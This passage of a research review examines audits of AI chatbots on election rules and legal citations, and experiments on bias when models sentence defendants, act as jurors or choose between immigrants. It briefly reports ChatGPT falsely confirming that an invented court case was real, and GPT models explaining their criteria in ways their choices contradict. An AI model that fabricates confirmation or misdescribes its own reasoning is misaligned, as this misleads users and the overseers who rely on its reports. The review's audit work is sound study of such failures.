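Questions about voting are easier to mark because officials publish the rules. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. They conclude that the outdated and wrong answers, 12% of the total, could seriously mislead a voter. The true share is probably higher, because their "incomplete" category includes answers that omit a step without which officials could reject a ballot.

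Many errors came from recent changes in the law. For the 2026 elections, Arizona voters had five calendar days after Election Day to fix a problem with their ballot signature. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. When nearly all models make the same mistake, the current rule is probably hard to find online. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% across models, which suggests some handled the available information much better than others.

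Models also did better when a question named the rule directly. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. An audit made up of narrow questions would therefore miss these omissions, which matter because a voter who doesn't know about a rule can't ask about it.

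GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%. The other four models, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 ordinary English questions, each asked once. With that many questions, the gap between the top two models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance, but the order within each group is not reliable. The researchers tested every model except Muse Spark through developer APIs, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps.

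A second audit also found large differences between products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents the results of this audit, conducted for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's contractor collected 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races, using the exact wording of common Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting rules were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

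| Audit | Questions | Wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting questions, three states | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Detailed voting rules, ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting rules, taken from common searches | 13.9% |

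The rise in the last three rows doesn't mean that chatbots got worse during 2026, because the studies tested different things. States United asked simple questions, such as when the primary is, while de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes and lawsuits. The 0% also excludes answers that States United counted as incomplete rather than wrong. These include the 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor that left out at least one declared candidate.

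Spanish speakers got worse help in both later audits. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The rest fell short mostly because they omitted details. In Gardner's data, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting got no usable answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These figures combine refusals with technical failures, so they don't show how often models refused.

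### Partisan sites behind the answers

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds can bias its answer even if the model is unbiased. This seems to be a small problem for ordinary questions about voting rules. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 60% of citations went to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits, and that no model tended to cite partisan sources.

Questions about candidates are more vulnerable to bad sourcing because there may be fewer neutral pages that answer them. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes sites of unknown origin that ChatGPT was citing. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) gives the details. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability.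 ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT cited this network of sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test.

The test was small and covered competitive races, some of which the network had targeted, so the rate of one half does not apply to election questions in general. The test does show that someone can influence an answer about a local candidate with very little material. The product also matters, since Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the sites.

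Auditors who count citations can miss such sites. An auditor who sorts sites by how they describe themselves would put the Kalamazoo Beacon under local news. In Gardner's data, local news supplied 31% of the citations for questions that repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, while partisan outlets supplied 8.3%. The contractor tested only attacks on Democrats, so the 8.3% may not apply to questions about Republicans.

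Some influential sites are weak sources even though they have no obvious party affiliation. The Ballot Brief is a small site whose founder uses AI agents to compile information on candidates. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. If the agents make a mistake, several chatbots can repeat it, and a reader who compares their answers may take the agreement as confirmation.

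Such agreement may be less common for Senate races. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about all 35 races in the 18 days before the midterms and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to candidates' websites, while Claude relied mainly on news, Wikipedia and polls. Campaign sites are a good source for what candidates promise, but a poor one for judging whether those promises are realistic.

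### Invented court cases

AI search tools sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Early in 2025, researchers at Columbia University gave eight of them extracts from news articles and asked where the extracts came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools made up links and seldom declined when they couldn't answer. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries and got 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

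In law, the same failure produces citations to cases that no court ever decided. Citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model that predicts likely text can easily produce one that looks right. Asking for a precedent on an unusual point makes this more likely, because the request assumes that one exists. Asking the model to confirm the case does not protect against the error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

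Legal research tools reduce the problem by searching a database of real cases before they answer. But a tool can still cite a real case for something the court didn't say, which is harder to notice than citing one that doesn't exist. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested three such tools in 2024 with about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

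| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same error rate, but Lexis+ AI was about three times as likely to give a lawyer a usable answer. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete, sourced answer to more than 60% of the questions. All three tools may have changed since 2024, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often they happen now.

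Courts keep receiving filings that cite invented cases. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had passed 500 decisions involving such citations by the end of 2025. In one UK asylum appeal that year, a judge found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters had cited cases that didn't exist. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed.

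### Who writes the reference answer?

Few audits cover migration, apart from research on how models summarise asylum interviews. De la Fuente and colleagues asked models leading questions, some of which included claims about noncitizens voting. The models rejected 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and endorsed about 1%, but they did worse on noncitizen voting than on specific, well-publicised stories of past election fraud.

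Migration is also harder to audit than voting rules because a correct figure can depend on a disputed definition. Suppose a country closes 1,000 asylum cases in a year. It grants 300, rejects 300 and closes 400 without a decision because the applicants withdrew or didn't appear. The success rate is 50% if only decided cases count (300 of 600) and 30% if all closed cases count (300 of 1,000). Someone who thinks most applicants need protection may prefer the first figure, and someone who thinks many claims are weak may prefer the second.

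If the auditor accepts only 50%, the true answer "30% of closed cases" counts as an error. The auditor's choice then affects the measured error rate, and a developer who trains a model to pass the test will train it to give the auditor's preferred figure. It would be fairer to accept either figure with its definition and to mark a bare "50%" or "30%" as incomplete.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argues that left and right increasingly disagree over basic facts, so no chatbot can give neutral answers that satisfy everyone. That is too pessimistic for a question like this one, because both sides could accept an answer that gives the two rates and explains the 400 cases between them, even if they still disagree about what those cases mean.

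## Do models treat defendants unequally when asked to judge them?

Most models that researchers have tested as judges give a different sentence when a detail that shouldn't matter changes, such as the defendant's gender or savings. The differences are mostly below 10%, and their direction varies between models, with some giving women longer sentences than men and others giving them shorter ones. Models' decisions also tend to vary less than those of human judges and jurors, but a model can still make the same unfair mistake in every case.

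### Measuring an effect on a sentence

Researchers can run an identity swap on a court case by asking a model to sentence each version of the file. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, did this with Polish shoplifting indictments. They varied the defendant's gender and number of children, and the value of the stolen item, and told two older models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, to act as a Polish judge. The sentences differed significantly, particularly for women with children. The researchers treated the item's value as legally irrelevant, which is doubtful because Polish courts may consider the size of the damage, so a longer sentence for stealing a more expensive item is not a sign of bias.

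A single pair of sentences is weak evidence of how a model treats defendants. In the invented results below, three models each sentenced a man and a woman twice in two cases. The right sentence is 12 months for the theft and 24 months for the burglary, whoever the defendant is.

| Model | Man, theft | Woman, theft | Man, burglary | Woman, burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 15 | 15, 9 | 21, 27 | 27, 21 |
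| B | 10, 10 | 14, 14 | 22, 22 | 26, 26 |
| C | 12, 12 | 18, 18 | 24, 24 | 18, 18 |

Model A's sentences vary at random but average 12 months for both the man and the woman. A tester who ran the theft case only once for each defendant would see 9 months for the man and 15 for the woman, and might suspect discrimination.

Model B consistently sentences the woman to four months more than the man, which is a difference between groups. It is equally accurate for both, since its sentences are always two months too short for the man and two months too long for the woman.

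Model C gives the man the correct sentence in both cases, but it gives the woman six months too many in one case and six months too few in the other. Both defendants therefore average 18 months, so a test of the average difference would not detect the difference in accuracy.

Small biases take many runs to detect when a model's sentences vary randomly, as Model A's do. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 months, a tester needs about 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-month difference at the usual 5% significance level.

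Real cases also differ in seriousness, so testers compare sentences within each case and then average the differences. They often use logarithms, so that a rise from 10 to 11 months counts about as much as a rise from 100 to 110. For n cases, the effect of being a woman is

α = (1/n) × Σ [ln(S_woman + 1) − ln(S_man + 1)],

where S is the sentence in months, and adding 1 allows for sentences of zero. The percentage change is roughly e^α − 1, so an α of 0.10 means sentences about 10.5% longer.

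### JudiFair: 1,100 cases, 161 versions

The broadest test of this kind is JudiFair, which Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) present in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese court documents and defined 65 labels, or details that could vary, with 161 possible values in total. Combining every document with every value gives 177,100 case facts. Twenty-five labels concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, and the other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

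For wealth, one version says the defendant has no savings and the other says the defendant has a million yuan. The researchers left out crimes for which a label matters legally, so they didn't use bribery when they varied occupation. They told each model to act as a judge and return only the offence, the verdict, the type of punishment and the number of months.

The researchers tested 16 models, including versions of Gemini, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, 15 of them ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word nearly every time.

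The first measure, inconsistency, is the share of documents for which the answer changes when a label's value changes. It averaged 21%, ranging from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. This measure can't separate the three problems in the invented example, because it counts any change in the answer. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, models can answer identical prompts differently even at temperature 0. Rerunning every case with its labels unchanged would have shown how much of the inconsistency was random.

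The second measure, bias, uses a regression for each label:

ln(S + 1) = γ + Σ α_j × Treated_j + Σ β_i × ID_i + ε.

Treated_j is 1 if the case has value j of the label and 0 otherwise, and α_j is the effect of that value compared with a reference value. The β terms give each document its own starting level, so the regression compares versions of the same case. ε is the variation left unexplained. With two values and complete data, the regression gives the same estimate as the formula for α above.

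The table converts some of the strongest published effects, and one smaller contrasting one, into percentages.

| Detail changed | Model | Change in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has no savings instead of a million yuan | LFM 7B | −40% |
| Judge has no savings instead of a million yuan | Gemini Flash 1.5 | +12% |
| Defendant belongs to an ethnic minority instead of the Han majority | Mistral Nemo | −13% |
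| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% |
| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | Qwen2.5 72B | −4% |
| Defendant has no savings instead of a million yuan | GLM 4 Flash | −11% |
| Higher court instead of a primary court | Llama 3.1 8B | +10% |

In their detailed results, Hu and colleagues report a significant effect of the defendant's gender for nine models, six of which gave women longer sentences. This conflicts with their statement that models with a gender effect generally treated women more leniently, as human courts do.

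The effect of the court may not come from prejudice. Higher courts usually try more serious cases, so a model may infer that the crime was worse than described in the file, which is still an error when the facts are identical. The effect of the judge's savings is harder to explain, since real judgments don't normally mention them. Such an odd detail in the file may have disturbed the answer.

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, repeats the regression using the distance between the model's sentence and the real one. The researchers found significant imbalance at both of their thresholds for 13 of the 15 models. On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months, or 219%. A prison term can't be more than 100% too short, so errors this large must come mainly from sentences that were too long.

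This makes the third measure hard to separate from the second. If a model gives everyone too long a sentence, anything that lengthens it further also increases the error. For example, Mistral Nemo and DeepSeek R1 32B gave women longer sentences, and their errors for women were 5.2 and 4.3 months larger. Accuracy here also means only closeness to what Chinese courts decided, so a model that perfectly copied a biased court would have no errors.

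### How many of these effects are real?

Some effects will appear by chance, as with the many pairs of parties in the Swedish study. Hu and colleagues mainly used a significance threshold of 0.1, at which one in ten comparisons without a real effect will look significant. They compared each label's other values with a reference value, which gives 96 comparisons per model, so a fair model would appear to have about ten biases.

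To check whether a model had more than chance would produce, they calculated the probability of at least k significant results in N comparisons:

P = Σ C(N, l) × τ^l × (1 − τ)^(N − l), summed from l = k to N,

where τ is the threshold and C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of N. LFM 40B had 12 significant results, which is unremarkable (P = 0.25). Phi 4 had 39, which chance can't plausibly explain, and the other 13 models had between 19 and 33. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. They aren't quite, because they reuse the same documents, but most models are so far above ten that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

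The test shows that a model is biased somewhere, but not which of the effects are real. The average model had 26 significant effects, of which about eight could be false. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here 96, which gives about 0.0005. Six of the seven effects in the table above pass. Mistral Nemo's shorter sentences for ethnic minorities fail, as do many smaller effects in the paper.

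Raising the temperature to 1 made answers more random and reduced the number of significant effects, from 39 to 12 for Phi 4. Randomness makes a difference harder to detect, so the count can fall even if the average difference stays the same and the model is no fairer.

The same problem weakens the finding that more accurate models were more biased. LFM 40B had the largest errors, the highest inconsistency and the fewest detected biases, perhaps because noise hid them. Comparing the sizes of the effects would be more informative than counting how many are significant.

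Model size, release date and country of origin (China or the US) had no significant effect on bias, although 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. All the models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small and didn't reason at length before answering. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the method rigorous but points out that it covers only Chinese law.

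### Sympathy and precedent

JudiFair can't show whether human judges would have reacted to the same details, because that requires people and models to decide the same case. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding another army's war crimes. About half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the rest received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal, though neither description had any bearing on his guilt.

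On average, the judges gave the precedent little weight and favoured the sympathetic defendant. Law students given the same task were more likely to follow the precedent and less influenced by sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the materials to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent, as the students tended to, and ignored sympathy. A check with other models largely confirmed this. In an earlier version of the paper, Posner and Saran (2025) tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges.

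The human benchmark shows that judges and models react differently to the same file, but not which of them decides better. Posner and Saran leave that open because legal scholars disagree about whether a judge should depart from a rule that seems to give an unjust result. But ignoring an irrelevant description does help in treating defendants equally.

With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges saw each version, so the size of their sympathy effect is uncertain. The two descriptions differ in both nationality and remorse, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A model that ignores sympathy may still be influenced by gender or wealth.

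### A mock jury of models

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which people had acted as jurors in a sexual assault trial. The experiment used 24 versions of an eight-page transcript, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and how long the accuser had waited before reporting the assault. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses.

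The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict (guilty verdicts divided by not guilty verdicts).

| Change in the transcript | Models' odds of a guilty verdict | Human mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | × 1.58 | More guilty verdicts |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | × 1.25 | No robust effect |
| Five accusers instead of one | × 18.16 | More guilty verdicts |
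| Reported after 5 years instead of 35 | × 1.60 | No robust effect |

The models convicted in 21% of their answers, compared with 49% for people, even though their average estimate of the probability of guilt was slightly higher (64%, compared with 59% for people). The models seem to have had a higher threshold for conviction.

The questionnaire probably did not cause the bias against White defendants. Before giving a verdict, the models had to answer nine questions, including one about how worried they were about appearing racist, and these questions could have influenced their verdicts. But a pilot study without them also found a bias against White defendants. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models associated sexual offences with White men. The result therefore may not apply to other crimes.

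The effect of several accusers is not clearly a bias. Five independent accusations are stronger evidence than one, although Sun and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to infer guilt in one case from other allegations. Courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, which does not imply that it is worthless.

The results also depended on whether the models judged defendants side by side or separately. When o1 compared two transcripts that differed only in the defendant's job, it rated the low-status defendant as more likely to be guilty. In separate judgements, the models convicted the high-status defendant more often. Neither GPT-4o nor o1 showed a significant racial preference in side-by-side comparisons, although the separate judgements had revealed one. A developer who asks a model to compare a Black and a White defendant directly could therefore miss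 a bias that affects its verdicts when it judges defendants separately.

People and models read the same transcripts, so the human benchmark is fairly good for comparing the direction of these effects, but it can't show that the people were right. The people were also mock jurors giving individual opinions, whereas real jurors deliberate together and their verdict affects a defendant's life.

Newer models can also reproduce jurors' biases when researchers give them a juror's background. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different ideological profiles and collected 432,000 decisions on controversial US criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from an opposing background and more lenient towards those like themselves. Because the models were playing assigned roles, this doesn't show that they favour defendants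 of either background when they have no role to play.

### Victims, doctors and famous companies

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, March 2026) tested whether models share two well-known human biases: the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people, and the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgements. Liu gave short cases to two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered each version of a case ten times, not counting refusals.

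| Difference measured | Human benchmark | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating of a victim of minor harm, compared with a non-victim (nine-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Damages owed by a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3.0 times | 1.6 to 3.0 times |
| Sentence of a doctor who stole from patients, compared with a receptionist | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| Likelihood of a death sentence when the expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale (ten-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

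The models favoured victims at least as much as people did, but prestige usually influenced the models less. These comparisons are loose, because Liu changed the original cases to stop models from recognising them and took the human figures from several earlier studies. With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.25 standard deviations. Some answers varied a lot even when nothing in the case changed, with ratings of how likely a death sentence was, for example, ranging from 3 to 9 out of 10.

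Liu also found that people gave lower ratings to a sexual assault victim who had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop, but models didn't. The models' result may only be a ceiling effect, because several of them gave the highest possible rating, 9.0, to almost everyone in these cases. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave it to the non-victim and to both kinds of victim.

### Why consistent sentences can be unfair

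*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, which the researchers take as a sign that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

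That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always answers "10 years" without reading the case is 2 years away, so it beats the judges on this test. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the program is wrong by 6 years and the judges by an average of 4.

The researchers argue that a model that beats this benchmark is closer to any plausible correct sentence, but one of these judges actually gave a sentence of 4 years. The benchmark can show that a model agrees with typical judges without showing that those judges are right, which there is good reason to doubt. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites studies in which judges were influenced by irrelevant numbers and treated members of other groups worse.

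Low variation is still worth having. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, it is unfair for one to serve three more years because of the judge assigned to the case. But variation is only one part of the error. For a sentence S and a right sentence s*, the average squared error is

E[(S − s*)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − s*)².

The first term is random variation, and the second is the error that remains after averaging many sentences. Suppose human judges are right on average for both men and women, with a standard deviation of 3 years, so their average squared error is 9. A model's sentences have a standard deviation of half a year and are right on average for men, but average 2 years too long for women. Its average squared error is 0.25 for men and 4.25 for women. The model is more accurate than the judges for both groups, but only the model discriminates against women.

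This model would score well on a test that measured only consistency. The two-year penalty would appear only if the tester also compared men and women in identical cases. Consistency isn't reassuring in Sun and colleagues' results either, though the example is less extreme. Claude's estimates of guilt varied least by far, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 22 to 32 for people, but it hardly ever convicted anyone.

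### Dialect in the defendant's words

A case file can reveal a person's background without stating it. In a 2024 study of models that are now old, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that the models judged speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, more harshly than speakers of standard American English. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the models were more likely to convict defendants who used the dialect and recommended harsher punishments for them, although the prompts didn't mention race.

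Newer models still show the underlying prejudice, at least when they rate people and texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from the US, Europe and China. All of them rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Sixteen models rated the writers as less intelligent, and sixteen rated them as less self-disciplined, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. The bias was less uniform when a name indicated the writer's race. A test that states the defendant's race or changes only the name could therefore underestimate the problem.

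Direct comparison seems to make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the traits of people who had written tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, and the gap in ratings grew when both tweets appeared together. The mock-jury study found the opposite for race, possibly because its transcripts stated the defendant's race, which may have let the models detect a test of racial bias, while the tweets didn't state the writer's race.

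Part of the prejudice may come from reward models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models often scored texts in mainstream White English higher than equivalent texts in African American English. The models also predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English. Training a language model with these scores could bias it against the dialect, but the study doesn't show how much of the prejudice this explains.

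Models were not asked for a verdict in any of the three newer studies. A model that rates a defendant as less self-disciplined might also give a longer sentence, but a low rating doesn't establish that. Repeating the 2024 criminal scenarios with current models would test it directly, provided that the defendant's statement means the same in both dialects.

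## Do models treat migrants and asylum seekers unequally?

When researchers asked two older OpenAI models to choose between would-be immigrants to the US, the models preferred women to men and some nationalities to others, although a job offer or an earlier illegal entry usually mattered much more. We still don't know whether the tools that British officials use in asylum cases treat applicants unequally. The Home Office, the ministry that decides these cases, has published how many AI-written summaries were flawed in a trial, but not whether the flaws were more common for some nationalities, languages or types of claim.

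### How much depends on the judge?

In US immigration courts, an asylum claim can succeed or fail depending on which judge hears it. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. If each judge had heard one typical Colombian claim, their decisions would have differed about 84% of the time. Two judges picked at random would usually differ less.

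Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) explains why the decision-maker matters so much in refugee cases. Applicants seldom have much outside evidence, so the result often depends on whether the official believes them, and the law sets few firm standards for judging credibility. Researchers have linked outcomes to judges' gender, experience and political affiliation, and to assumptions about how memory works.

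A single model could make these decisions more consistent but, as with court sentences, they would still be unfair if the model had learned officials' prejudices from past decisions. Testers can't determine whether a model is fair by comparing its decisions with past ones because, as Verfassungsblog points out, past decisions are too arbitrary to serve as correct answers.

### Ten thousand pairs of immigrants

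*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and April 2024. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the same method would work on current models.

Researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which Americans chose between fictional immigrants, this time using two models. Each of 10,000 random pairs listed nine attributes per applicant: gender, education, English skills, country of origin, profession, work experience, job plans, reason for applying and earlier trips to the US. The prompt told the model to imagine being a US immigration officer and choose the applicant with the better case for admission. Both models made a choice every time.

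Mao and Zhao then fitted a logit model, a formula that gives each attribute a weight. An applicant's score is the sum of the weights, and the probability of choosing applicant A over applicant B is

P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Two applicants with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and attributes they share don't affect the result. For GPT-4, a contract with a US employer adds 4.39 more to an applicant's score than a plan to look for work after arriving. If A has the contract and B has only the plan but is otherwise identical, GPT-4 chooses A with a probability of e^4.39 / (e^4.39 + 1), or 98.8%. The paper's figure of a 97.5% higher probability of acceptance is the difference between A's 98.8% and B's 1.2%.

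The table converts some of the published weights in the same way. Each figure is the chance that the first applicant is chosen over a second who is otherwise identical.

| First applicant, compared with the second | Americans surveyed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a US job contract, instead of planning to look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Once entered without authorisation, instead of never visiting | 36% | 33% | 2% |
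| Used an interpreter, instead of speaking fluent English | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Escaping persecution, instead of joining family | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Man, instead of woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Iraqi, instead of Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Mexican, instead of Indian | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| German, instead of Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |

The method partly explains why the models' preferences look much stronger than people's. People disagree with one another and sometimes answer carelessly, which pulls all their weights towards zero, while a single model answers more consistently. Comparing each weight with another from the same column is safer. Relative to the value of a college degree, GPT-4 penalised unauthorised entry about two and a half times as heavily as people did. GPT-3.5 penalised it only about half as heavily as people did, although its 33% in the table is close to their 36%.

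### What the models said about nationality and what they chose

Mao and Zhao conclude that nationality was not a major factor in the models' choices, because most of the country weights were not statistically significant. Most of GPT-3.5's weights were not, but five of GPT-4's nine were significant at the usual 5% level. Each test also compares a country only with India, so it can miss a gap between two other countries. The published weights imply that GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Mexican 65% of the time, a preference as strong as the surveyed Americans' preference for someone with a job contract.

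The researchers also asked the models to explain their criteria, and the explanations didn't match the choices. GPT-4 wrote that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, yet it chose Iraqis and Sudanese more often than Indians. GPT-3.5 wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but it favoured women in its choices. Mao and Zhao's claim that the models favoured Germany and France over Poland rests on these explanations, but in its choices GPT-4 weighted Poland slightly above Germany and clearly above France. A developer who relies on a model's explanation of its criteria could therefore look for bias in the wrong place.

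GPT-4's preference for Iraqis may reflect the fact that Iraqis are more likely than Indians to need protection, rather than prejudice. Testing this would require checking whether the preference was limited to applicants escaping persecution, but the researchers estimated one weight per country for all applicants together. The random design also produced some strange cases, such as a German construction worker fleeing persecution.

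The preference for fluent English may harm applicants of some nationalities more than any weight given to their country. Needing an interpreter hurt an applicant far more than any nationality did, and people from countries where few speak English need one more often. Verfassungsblog calls this proxy discrimination, which means that a model uses a seemingly neutral feature linked to a protected one. An identity swap that changed only the applicant's country would not detect this effect.

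None of this shows how GPT-4 would have decided an asylum claim. Officials assess each claim separately and ask whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution, rather than which of two people is more useful to the economy. The Refugee Convention also restricts penalties for refugees who enter a country illegally. A model that treated unauthorised entry as almost disqualifying would be applying the wrong test, but the prompt asked only which case was "better for admission". The Americans in the original survey were also stating personal preferences. Mao and Zhao take the similarity between the models' choices and the respondents' as a sign that models could help with immigration cases, but matching public preferences is different from applying the law.

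### What the Home Office tools do

British officials use two language-model tools to prepare information in real asylum cases, but the officials still decide the claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can be more than 50 pages long, into a short summary for the official deciding the claim. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style tool that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation that wants both tools suspended.

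Both tools write new text, so they can omit or distort a fact even when the original document is correct. The country notes are already summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out, so the policy tool gives officials a summary of a summary.

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024. In the test, some officials used a tool and others worked as usual. The results were published in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

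| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Effect found on the quality of decisions | None | None |

The time savings are plausible but uncertain. Officials recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available. The published account doesn't say that the Home Office assigned officials to the groups at random, so those with the tool may have been faster anyway. Norris (2026) adds in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that a Cabinet Office evaluation team reviewed and agreed the methods.

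### Why the pilot couldn't show that the summaries were safe

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before any official in the pilot used it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The finding that summaries didn't affect decisions therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilot didn't test what happens when an official receives a flawed summary, which is the main risk in everyday use.

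The test of decision quality was also weak. Reviewers examined a sample of decisions and upheld similar shares in both groups, but the Home Office gives neither the shares nor the sample size. Even if they had reviewed all 334 cases in one group and all 95 in the other, and normally upheld 90% of decisions, the gap between the groups would have had to be about 10 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reviewers would also have had to check the transcript to notice that a summary had left something out.

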